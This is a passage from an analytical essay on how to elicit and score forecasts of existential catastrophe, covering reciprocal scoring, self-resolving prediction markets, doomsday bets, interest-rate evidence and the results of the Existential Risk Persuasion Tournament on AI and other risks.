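People who refuse to give a probability still have to guess, however. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident about this either. They could defend the claim without estimating the total risk by describing how restrictions might do harm, but they would still have to judge whether that harm outweighs any danger the restrictions prevent.

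Their argument shows that no figure for AI has support comparable to the asteroid estimates or the survival bound. It doesn't show that all AI figures are equally arbitrary, because evidence can bear on parts of an estimate even if it can't settle the whole. Suppose a critic accepts all of Carlsmith's numbers except the third, and thinks there is only a 1% chance that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive. The critic's overall estimate is about 0.13%, some forty times lower than Carlsmith's. Neither estimate is based on a reference class, but experiments on how reliably developers can control their systems could give Carlsmith or the critic a reason to revise their estimate. Whether a forecaster's record on other questions can make such a judgement more trustworthy is a separate problem.

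## Scoring forecasts whose outcome cannot be awaited

When a probability has no theory or set of past cases behind it, we might still trust it if the forecaster has been right about similar questions. But establishing that record requires scoring forecasts, and forecasts of existential catastrophe are hard to score. The outcome may come decades too late for the score to be useful. The events are so rare that even a long list of questions may not include one that happened. And if the catastrophe does happen, nobody will be left to reward for predicting it.

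Forecasters who can be paid only if an event doesn't happen have a reason to understate its probability. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a manager who wants to know how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay an adviser for accuracy once the quarter is over. A bankrupt firm can't pay, so the adviser should report a probability of zero, whatever she believes, because she benefits from accuracy only if the firm survives.

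The same is true of extinction. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, and the organisers can apply the Brier score only if humanity survives. Her expected penalty is

(1 − q) × p²

This is smallest when p is zero, whether she believes the risk is 1% or 90%. After a milder catastrophe she might have some chance c of still collecting. Her best report is then

p = qc / (qc + 1 − q)

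If she believes the risk is 10% and expects a 50% chance of collecting after a catastrophe, she should report about 5%.

A low chance of being scored does no harm if it is the same for every outcome. Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule stays proper when organisers apply it only some of the time. For example, researchers could ask forecasters which of ten published studies would hold up if repeated, then repeat one chosen at random. The forecasters don't know which study will be repeated, so they do best to answer honestly about all ten.

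### Scoring against a later forecast

Organisers can score long-range forecasts sooner by comparing them with what forecasters believe a few years later. *Save 2050* (2026), a proposal for a prediction platform, compares this to futures markets, where traders settle their gains and losses every day instead of waiting for delivery. The platform would score long-range predictions at intervals, using early indicators and the consensus of later forecasters.

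Suppose a woman thinks that well-informed forecasters in 2031 are equally likely to put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 2% or 8%. Her best prediction of their forecast is the average, 5%. If she trusts them to use the evidence well, 5% should also be her own probability of extinction, so she can report what she believes and be scored against their forecast in 2031.

However, there will be no forecasters in 2031 if humanity has died out by then. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% chance before 2031 and, if humanity survives until then, a 4% chance afterwards. Her total is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.04, or almost 5%, but she gets the best expected score by reporting 4%, because she is scored only if humanity survives to 2031. If the organisers asked separately about the years before 2031, she would do best to answer zero for the same reason.

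### Reciprocal scoring

The wait shrinks to days if forecasters predict what another group is saying now. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose the following procedure:

1. The organisers recruit people with good forecasting records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Both groups answer the same question.
3. The organisers find the median answer in each group.
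4. They pay each forecaster according to how close her answer is to the other group's median.

Nobody needs to know the true answer to score these forecasts, so it is not obvious why forecasters would try to find it. Karger and colleagues explain the incentive with three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. The three win a prize only if they all give the same figure. They could say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. Any of these wins if everyone chooses it, so the prize alone doesn't guarantee effort. But suppose Anna always does the modelling, Bob and Charlie know this, and everyone who does the modelling gets the same result. Bob and Charlie can then win only by doing it too.

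This argument is weaker when the target is a median. If Anna's eleven teammates all say 100 million, their team's median is 100 million whatever she says, and the other team does best to say 100 million as well. Forecasters therefore need to expect careful work from most of the other group, not just one person, which is a good reason to recruit people who care about their reputation for accuracy.

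Karger and colleagues consider four ways forecasters might fail to make an honest effort. Someone who thinks the other group is biased might copy the bias, though this is less likely if everyone in that group has a strong record. Someone might ignore a useful article in a little-known language because the other group won't have read it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Whoever finds it still has to persuade enough teammates to move the median. Some forecasters might be lazy, so organisers can require visible contributions to discussions and reward good explanations. Finally, friends in different groups might agree on their answers. Organisers can make this harder by keeping membership secret and using more than two groups.

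### Experiments with reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues first tested the method on questions whose answers they could check. In June 2021 they asked 1,284 people, recruited online, ten questions about the last day of that month. These included the price of oil, the temperature in New York and the number of new Covid cases in India. They assigned people at random to three groups. The first competed for $100 prizes for accuracy. The second competed for the same prizes by predicting the answers of 17 superforecasters. The third could win $100 in a random draw, regardless of accuracy.

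| Group | People | Median error, best guesses | Median error, full range of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored against the outcome | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Errors are given in standard deviations from the random-draw group's average, so a lower number means greater accuracy. People scored against superforecasters did clearly better than the random-draw group, and their best guesses were about as accurate as those of people scored against the outcome. Participants also gave a range of possible values for each answer, and the ranges from people scored against the outcome were slightly better.

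These results are encouraging, but as Lehmann points out, the participants predicted a separate panel of superforecasters, whereas the proposed method would have them predict another group like their own. They may have assumed that the superforecasters knew much more than they did, in which case the obvious way to predict them was to look for the truth. The superforecasters were also competing for prizes based on the real outcomes, an incentive that neither group would have on a question about extinction in 2100.

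The second experiment, in the summer of 2020, was closer to the intended use. Two teams of about a dozen highly accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid in 2020 and 2021, and how each of 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the total. Nobody could observe how many people would have died under policies the government didn't adopt, so Karger and colleagues used reciprocal scoring.

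The teams ranked the policies in a similar order. For deaths prevented in 2020, the correlation between their rankings was 0.83, where 1 would mean identical rankings. But both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news reports, so they might have agreed even if those sources were wrong.

The forecasters were much less successful at predicting total deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, while the official count was just under 379,000, about 35% higher. For 2021 they predicted about 110,000, but the count had already reached nearly 317,000 by the end of September. The 2020 count was, however, close to the level they thought deaths had a 25% chance of exceeding. They could have misjudged the size of the epidemic and still known which policies would help most. Later studies supported parts of their ranking, such as the small effect they expected from banning gatherings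 of more than 50 people. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked as the most effective single policy.

Nineteen participants completed a survey afterwards. Twelve said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, and put the average difference at about 15%.

Lehmann reviewed more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers without checking them against the truth. He found only sparse and generally weak evidence that they work, and advises against using them in policy yet. Many of the methods are so complicated that people can't see how their answers affect their pay, so the incentive is unlikely to make them more honest. He does report promising results from Atanasov and colleagues, who found that, for improbable events, scoring people against a combination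 of others' forecasts improved their accuracy about as much as scoring them against the outcome.

### Shared errors and published anchors

Forecasters who are paid to agree may leave out what only they know. Lehmann describes a game in which two players see the same picture and win if they give it the same label. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx should still write "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

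Something similar can happen with probabilities. Suppose an earlier tournament published a median of 1% for some catastrophe, and a forecaster's own research suggests 5%. Weighting the two equally, she believes 3%. She expects the other group's research to suggest 3% on average, since that is her best estimate. They will average this with the published 1% and believe about 2%, so she should report 2%. But if they reason as she does, they will report about 1.5%, and she should lower her answer again. Repeating this reasoning takes her to 1.25% and eventually to 1%, so neither group's research affects the result, even if it is good.

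Karger and colleagues' mathematical model avoids this because its forecasters begin with no shared information. The modeled forecasters also care about the truth for its own sake. In the example, if everyone cared about the truth as much as about the prize, the forecaster would report about 2.3%, which is better than 1% but still below the 3% she believes.

In their 2022 report on existential risk, Karger and colleagues write that reciprocal scoring fails if forecasters can take lazy shortcuts, so it is critical that the groups not know each other's starting views. This became harder to ensure after the 2022 tournament, which used reciprocal scoring and published its median forecasts. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* warns that future forecasters may start from those medians and adjust them only slightly. Later tournaments might then show more agreement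 even if nobody had learned anything new about the risk.

Karger and colleagues accept that agreement between teams "may reflect shared misconceptions". They therefore treat reciprocal scores as imperfect substitutes for real outcomes, to be trusted only if they prove useful, for example by predicting events that people can check. They suggest pairing each question about a distant outcome with a reciprocal question that the organisers can score immediately, and testing whether reciprocal forecasts made in one year predict early indicators in the next. They expect reciprocal forecasts to lose accuracy more slowly than ordinary ones as the horizon lengthens, but acknowledge that nobody knows how quickly either will become less accurate.

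These tests could expose a team that was wrong about the next few years, but not an error that affected only the final step. Two teams might correctly predict every advance in AI up to 2040 and still share a false belief about whether people could control the resulting systems.

If the prize depends on the squared distance from the other group's median, reciprocal scoring, like the Brier score, barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. A forecaster who says 0.01% when the median is 1% loses almost none of the prize, although she has underestimated the median by a factor of a hundred.

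### Markets that close without an outcome

In an ordinary prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so someone must eventually find out whether it did. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market that uses the last trader's forecast, instead of the outcome, to determine payouts.

Traders arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a small fixed chance of closing. When it closes, the organisers pay each earlier trader according to how much her forecast improved on the one before it, using the final forecast r as a stand-in for the truth. If the previous forecast was q₀ and hers is q, her payment is

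r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

A forecaster who raises the forecast from 5% to 10% gains about 0.036 units if the final forecast is 12% and loses about 0.017 units if it is 5%.

The last few traders receive a flat fee instead, because a trader who forecasts shortly before the end can gain by misleading the person who sets the result. In an example from Srinivasan and colleagues, a trader's evidence supports 49%, but she could pretend that it supports 99%, and the next trader, who knows almost nothing, would believe her. If he set the result, she would score −0.055 for lying and −0.693 for telling the truth (higher is better). Earlier traders are followed by people who bring enough new information to make the effect of a lie fade. Since the market closes at random, nobody knows in advance who will set the result.

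Under these rules, Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that no trader can expect to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. Everyone could also repeat the same forecast regardless of what they know, but they would earn nothing because no one would improve on an earlier forecast.

The proof assumes that traders reason perfectly, start from the same probabilities and have independent evidence. The last assumption is doubtful for existential risk, where many forecasters have read the same arguments. Suppose a market starts at 1%, and five traders each have evidence that is 1.5 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If their evidence is independent, they should raise the forecast to about 7%. If all five have read the same article, they should raise it only to 1.5%. Traders who mistake the article for five separate pieces of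 evidence will still raise the forecast to about 7%, and the market will pay them for doing so.

Later proposals address some weaknesses of this design but leave others. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) questions the assumption that each person trades only once, and expects such a market to be hard to run without controlling who can join. A person who could return under another name might get several chances to influence the result. *Evidence Markets* (2026) would let traders submit evidence as well as probabilities, so that others could see why the forecast had moved. It considers having participants check one another's evidence, but finds that the usual guarantees of honesty don't straightforwardly apply when the same people also trade. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) modifies a prediction market for scientific questions so that traders' gains and losses depend on the information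 they reveal.

Srinivasan and colleagues regard experiments as the most important next step. Their proof shows how ideal traders could behave, but real traders might not understand the rules or might not trust others to be honest.

### Catching a forecaster who never goes below 1%

Ordinary scoring still works for observable rare events, and a forecaster's record on these might show whether she exaggerates small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that showing this would take far too many questions. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different questions. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and both forecasters know them. F reports them exactly. G does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million.

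F is the better forecaster, but Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that to have a 95% chance of seeing this in the forecasters' scores, you would need around a hundred million questions with logarithmic scoring or around a trillion with Brier scoring. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating very small risks.

These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. Even a perfect forecaster gets a bad score when something unlikely happens, so differences in luck hide the small difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, most of this luck would cancel out, because both would give the same forecast and get the same score whenever the true probability was 1% or more.

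Narayanan and Kapoor don't work out this case, but their assumptions are enough to do so. Only one question in a hundred has a true probability p below 1%. On such a question, the logarithmic scores differ as follows:

- If the event does not happen, F does better by about 0.01 − p.
- If it happens, G does better by ln(0.01/p).

Averaged over all values of p below 1%, F's advantage is about 0.0025 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. After n of these questions, F's expected lead is 0.0025n and the standard deviation of the lead is 0.05√n. For F to have a 95% chance of being ahead, the expected lead must be about 1.645 standard deviations:

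0.0025n = 1.645 × 0.05√n

This gives an n of about 1,100. The calculation assumes the total lead follows a bell curve, which is only roughly true because so few of the events happen. Allowing for this raises n to about 1,400. If the organisers don't select questions with low probabilities, they need a hundred times as many. The same method gives slightly lower figures for the Brier score.

| How F and G are compared | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
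|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | About 100 million | About 1 trillion |
| The same questions, all probabilities | About 140,000 | About 100,000 |
| The same questions, true probability below 1% | About 1,400 | About 1,000 |

The organisers can find useful questions without knowing the true probabilities, by choosing those where G assigns a probability of 1% and F assigns a lower one.

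Larger exaggerations are easier to detect. Suppose G gives 1% to 300 unrelated events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. Almost certainly none of them will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about 5%. It would take about 30,000 such events to get equally strong evidence against a forecast of 1 in 10,000.

The harder problem is finding events similar enough to an existential catastrophe. Someone who did well in a tournament on a thousand improbable bank failures, storms and election results might still exaggerate the danger from AI. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with an election expert who predicts, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year, a prediction his record wouldn't make believable. The events also need to be largely independent, because a thousand questions about the same pandemic would provide much less evidence than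 a thousand about unrelated dangers.

Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who is unsure of a probability should report her mean estimate. If she thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, she should report about 0.5%, which is also the right probability for a bet, as in the earlier example of two possible failures. The score therefore gives her no reason to report more than she believes. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that it encourages people to report the high end of their range, because saying zero about something that then happens brings an infinite penalty, but they acknowledge in a footnote that the best report is the mean.

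### Betting on the end of the world

A bet on a catastrophe can avoid the problem of collecting afterwards if the person who doubts the danger pays first. The person who expects the catastrophe can spend the money beforehand, and pays back a larger amount if the world survives.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet like this in 2017 with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of human extinction. Caplan paid $100 up front. Yudkowsky agreed to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030.

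To find the probability at which this bet is fair, we need to compare it with an ordinary investment. At a real interest rate of 2% a year, $100 grows to about $129 in 13 years. If p is the probability that AI ends the world by the deadline, the expected repayment is $200 × (1 − p). The two are equal when

200 × (1 − p) = 129

so p is about 35%. If money is all they care about, Caplan should accept the bet if he thinks the risk is lower than this, and Yudkowsky should accept if he thinks it is higher. Their agreement doesn't show how far apart they are. Caplan could believe 0.001% or 30%, and Yudkowsky could believe 40% or 99%.

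The result also depends heavily on the interest rate. At 4% the break-even probability is about 17%, and at 5.5% it is roughly zero, because $100 would double in 13 years anyway. Someone who would otherwise have to borrow at a higher rate could profit from the same terms even if he thought the world was safe. With only $100 at stake, either side might also care more about publicity than money.

Credit risk, the chance that a borrower won't repay, can hide what the lender believes about extinction. Suppose a man thinks there is only a 1% chance of extinction by 2030, but a 40% chance that the borrower won't pay if the world survives. His expected repayment is $200 × 0.99 × 0.6, or about $119, so he is better off investing his $100. Someone who knew only that he had refused the bet might think he feared extinction.

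The lender could ask for security, but this can defeat the purpose of the bet. If the borrower has to keep $200 in a locked account, she has no extra money to spend before the catastrophe. A house would work better, because she could pledge it to the lender and still live in it.

For small probabilities, these problems have a larger effect than the risk itself. With a 0.1% chance of extinction over 13 years, the fair repayment on $100 rises from $129.36 to $129.49. A lender with even slight doubts about being repaid would want more than 13 cents to cover them.

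### What interest rates might reveal

Ordinary saving resembles a doomsday bet because savers give up money now and benefit only if they are alive to spend it later. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish used this to argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates can show whether investors expect AI to transform or destroy the world soon.

If people expect to die soon, they have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. Suppose savers would want a real return of 2% in a safe world. If there is a yearly probability h that everyone dies, they need a rate r such that

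(1 + r) × (1 − h) = 1.02

A 10% chance of extinction over ten years, or about 1.05% a year, would raise the real interest rate from 2% to about 3.1%. AI that made people much richer could also raise rates, because people who expect to be rich later have less reason to save now. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that long-term real rates were too low for investors to be expecting either outcome in the near future.

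We couldn't infer from high rates which outcome investors expected, but low rates would be evidence that they expected neither. But low rates are weak evidence about smaller risks. Ord's estimate of one in six over a century, about 0.18% a year, would raise the rate in this example only from 2% to 2.2%. Changes in government borrowing or inflation expectations could easily hide such a small difference.

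Another objection is that financial markets may be bad at combining beliefs about extinction. An investor who notices that a company's shares are too cheap can buy them and profit when the company does well. An investor who correctly expects extinction can bet that interest rates will rise, but she profits only if other investors come to agree with her while there is still time to spend the money. She could also borrow to spend more now, but only as much as lenders allow. A small group of well-informed people might therefore have almost no effect on rates, which would mainly reflect what everyone else believed.

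## Asking forecasters and checking their record

We can learn little about small risks of extinction from market prices, but we can ask people directly, choosing those who have studied the dangers or forecast other events accurately. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Some of the tournament's short-range questions now have answers, so we can compare the forecasters' accuracy on those questions with their beliefs about extinction.

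### How the tournament worked

The tournament had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among them. Hadshar reverses these numbers, but also reports answers on AI from 88 superforecasters, which would be impossible if only 80 had taken part.

Most of the experts worked on the dangers at universities, research laboratories or think tanks. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions online, experts with experts and superforecasters with superforecasters. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated the questions again before submitting new individual forecasts. The process had four stages and covered 59 questions. Many of these covered several dates, which is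 presumably why the institute later counted 172.

For dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say. Participants could also win bonuses for persuasive explanations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* remarks that, despite these incentives, the method mostly consisted of asking people with good records for their honest impressions.

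The experts were volunteers, and probably not typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats existential risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The reader suspected that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including arguments that AI might kill everyone. The organisers didn't give the personality test that could have checked this, so we can't tell how much selection raised the experts' estimates.

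### What the forecasters predicted

These are the superforecasters' median forecasts for 2100. The last column divides the second figure by the first to show roughly how often they expected a catastrophe to lead to extinction.

| Danger | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 9.05% | 1% | 11% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
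| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
| Other natural dangers | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |

The organisers asked about pathogens only in a survey after the tournament, because their funders worried that a long discussion might spread dangerous information. Those two rows therefore come from quick answers that nobody debated.

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters. The median domain expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause and a 6% chance of extinction. For AI alone, the specialists' medians were 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, which makes extinction about a quarter as likely as catastrophe. The superforecasters' medians put that ratio only slightly lower, at 18%. So the two groups disagreed mainly about how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe, and less about how likely such a catastrophe was to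 kill everyone.

The superforecasters' median estimates for the separate dangers add up to a 0.47% chance of extinction, less than half of the 1% they gave for all causes. The gap may not be a mistake, because the sum of several medians can differ from the median of the totals. Suppose three people each give a different danger a 3% chance of causing extinction and give the other two no chance. The median for every danger is zero, although each person's total is 3%. Some participants may also have rounded their total to 1%, or allowed for dangers that the organisers hadn't listed.

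The survival record discussed earlier suggests that natural dangers have at most about a 0.09% chance of ending humanity by 2100. The superforecasters' estimate for these dangers, 0.0043%, is about twenty times lower, so it is consistent with that limit. The record can't be used to check the figures for AI, nuclear weapons or engineered pathogens in the same way.

Even the ranking of the dangers is uncertain. The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Ord thought engineered pathogens were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause existential catastrophe, which is a broader outcome than extinction. The tournament's nuclear specialists gave a 0.55% chance of extinction from nuclear weapons, several times Ord's 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war.

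The superforecasters gave low estimates of the risk from AI but thought it deserved more attention. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 or 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Participants also divided $50 billion in an imagined world with no existing spending on these risks. In the final survey, the superforecasters gave the largest share of that money to nuclear weapons. They may have thought that AI needed less money in total than nuclear weapons but was currently receiving too little.

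### Disagreement within the groups

Individual forecasts can differ widely from the median. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* analyses the individual answers, excluding those of exactly zero. A participant at the fifth percentile gave AI causing human extinction by 2100 a chance of about one in a million. The median AI expert gave it 3%, about 30,000 times as high.

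Between 3% and 6% of participants, depending on the danger, answered exactly zero, and most of them were superforecasters. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise odds of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. A reader commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* called such answers "a pretty bad sign", but wondered whether rounding had produced some of them.

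When forecasts vary this widely, the choice between the mean and the median can affect the result more than anything the forecasters discussed. The superforecasters' median for AI extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, but one superforecaster gave 21.9% in the first stage. If the other 87 had all answered zero, the mean would still have been about 0.25%, or roughly 2,500 times the median.

Some analysts prefer the geometric mean, which multiplies the n forecasts together and takes the nth root. The example below applies three averages to the answers of five imaginary forecasters.

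| Forecasts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.11% |
| The same, but the highest is 40% | 0.1% | 8.2% | 0.13% |
| The same, but the lowest is 0 | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0 |

The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried forecaster, the median stays the same however high her answer is, and a single zero reduces the geometric mean to zero. A reader who thinks one of the five has the right probability, but has no idea which, should use the mean. If the reader suspects the highest answer was careless, she has good reason to prefer the median. The institute reports medians, so a newspaper that sets them beside another group's mean could make the two groups seem to disagree widely when they don't.

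The published margins of error are also easy to misread. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the superforecasters' median forecast of total extinction is only about twice the lower end. This means the tournament measured the typical superforecaster's opinion precisely, but that opinion could still be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. These dangers have little in common technically, so part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in how fragile people think the world is. Treating one person's estimates for AI and nuclear war as separate judgements may therefore count the same attitude twice.

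### Why few people changed their minds

Four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts, which is surprising if both sides were trying to learn from each other. Suppose a superforecaster gives AI extinction a 0.4% chance and finds that an equally careful expert, who has read different things, gives it 3%. The expert's opinion is evidence, so she should move towards it unless she has some reason to trust her own judgement much more. By the same reasoning, the expert should move towards hers.

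*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when nobody could soon prove them wrong. It notes that the strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. This pattern fits the paper's explanation, but it would also appear if those participants sincerely expected AI to become dangerous only later.

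Several participants blamed the way the discussion worked. One spent about 90 minutes on an early pandemic forecast, then often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten the details by the time it came. Another had wanted to talk to people directly, because comment threads seemed inadequate for such complicated questions. A third thought that belonging to rival teams had made people stubborn. Half the experts had also left, so the superforecasters had fewer people to argue with. The tournament therefore doesn't show that these disagreements would survive a better discussion. However, a smaller and more intensive project by the institute also left its two sides far apart, with the worried participants giving a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 and the sceptics giving 0.12%.

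### People who predicted others well

The participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts, a skill the institute calls intersubjective accuracy, gave lower estimates of risk. This was true of both superforecasters and experts, and for every source of risk. For AI extinction by 2100, the best fifth of superforecasters had a median estimate of 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best fifth of AI experts had a median of 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts, but that fifth contained only five people.

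People who are good at predicting other people's opinions may be good judges in general, in which case we should trust their lower estimates. Hadshar cites evidence that people who do well at reciprocal scoring also tend to do well on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether this holds over decades.

A simpler explanation for the superforecasters' higher scores as a group is that many of them know each other and have spent years discussing forecasts together. They were better than the experts at predicting what other superforecasters would say, but not at predicting what experts would say. But this familiarity can't explain the gap between good and bad predictors *within* each group.

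A different bias could explain that gap. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's forecasts would be. Suppose everyone assumes that others agree with them. A woman who puts the risk at 0.1% will underestimate the superforecasters' median of 0.38% by about a quarter of a percentage point and the experts' 3% by about three points. A man who puts it at 30% will overestimate both by more than 25 points. If the organisers measure errors in percentage points, she scores much better than he does, although both made the same mistake. The lower estimates of people with good scores are therefore only weak evidence that the risk is low, and better evidence that the most worried participants didn't realise how unusual their views were.

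### Percentages, odds and comparisons

Small probabilities are also hard to survey because people's answers can depend on the format they are asked to use. In titotal's example, the public's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI fell sharply when people answered in the form "1 in X". The same happened with extinction from all causes. In the institute's survey of 912 college graduates, the median was 5% when people answered with a percentage. In the follow-up, which used the "1 in X" form, it was 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

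The follow-up included ten examples for comparison, ranging from a coin landing tails (1 in 2) to a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median answer was just below 1 in 10 million, which suggests that people may have looked for something that felt even less likely than the presidential example and written a slightly larger number after "1 in".

But the format could matter too. A reader of the institute's announcement argued that people usually see percentages when the chances are between 5% and 95%, as in elections, and see "1 in a million" when they read about lotteries. Another reader expected the examples to matter more, and proposed giving one group rare events written as percentages and another group common events written as odds. If the first group gave lower estimates, the examples would be the more likely cause. A complete test would need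 four groups, one for each combination of format and type of example.

People also give different answers when they respond in words instead of percentages. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* describes two American surveys. In the earlier one, an estimated 66% of the public considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". When the later survey asked for a percentage, the median was 15% and the mean 26%. Opinions may have changed between the surveys, but it would be strange if they had changed that much so quickly. Many respondents probably mean something much less precise by 15% than a forecaster would.

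We don't know how strongly the format affects the people in the tournament. An institute staff member expected a smaller effect than on the public, because most of the experts had already formed opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A reader replied that the estimates could still be far off. If the change of format lowered the experts' estimates a thousandfold, far less than it lowered the public's, their 3% estimate for AI would become 0.003%.

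Comparisons with familiar chances can help forecasters understand what they are claiming. The chance of throwing twenty heads in a row is about one in a million, or 0.0001%, which was the superforecasters' estimate for human extinction from AI by 2030. The chance of thirteen heads in a row is about 0.01%, their estimate for an AI catastrophe by that date. Someone who can't feel the difference between 0.0001% and 0.01% may still have an opinion about whether thirteen heads or twenty is the better comparison. But the public survey suggests that comparisons can also push people towards a particular answer. Organisers could give different participants different comparisons and treat the answers as reliable only if they agreed.

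After the tournament, the institute made finding and validating better methods for low probabilities a research topic, according to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. In 2025 it still listed this work as forthcoming. Until experiments testing such methods include experts and superforecasters, a forecast of 0.01% and one of 0.001% may differ mostly in how the forecasters use small numbers.

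### What had happened by 2025

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had badly underestimated progress in AI. The first three rows of the table cover tests of mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

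| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four results were independent, we could multiply these likelihood ratios and get about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress. But rapid improvement in the same kind of AI system probably explains all four. If we treat them as a single result, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

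On climate technology, both groups were too optimistic, and the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from experts. The experts also expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did on the AI questions, where it made their forecasts more accurate.

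Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

But individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

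The simple rules did well partly because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. This limits what we can learn about extinction from their success. Someone using the no-change rule would predict human survival every year, and would be right every year until humans went extinct.

### Accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The institute also compared each participant's accuracy in predicting events up to 2025 with their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

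These results count against a popular argument among both sceptics and worried people, that participants on the other side were simply bad forecasters. The much stronger conclusion that accuracy has nothing to do with being right about extinction would need better evidence than 38 questions can provide.

One reason is that a score on 38 questions contains a lot of luck. Chance makes the measured correlation smaller than the true one:

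measured correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation in scores that is due to skill)

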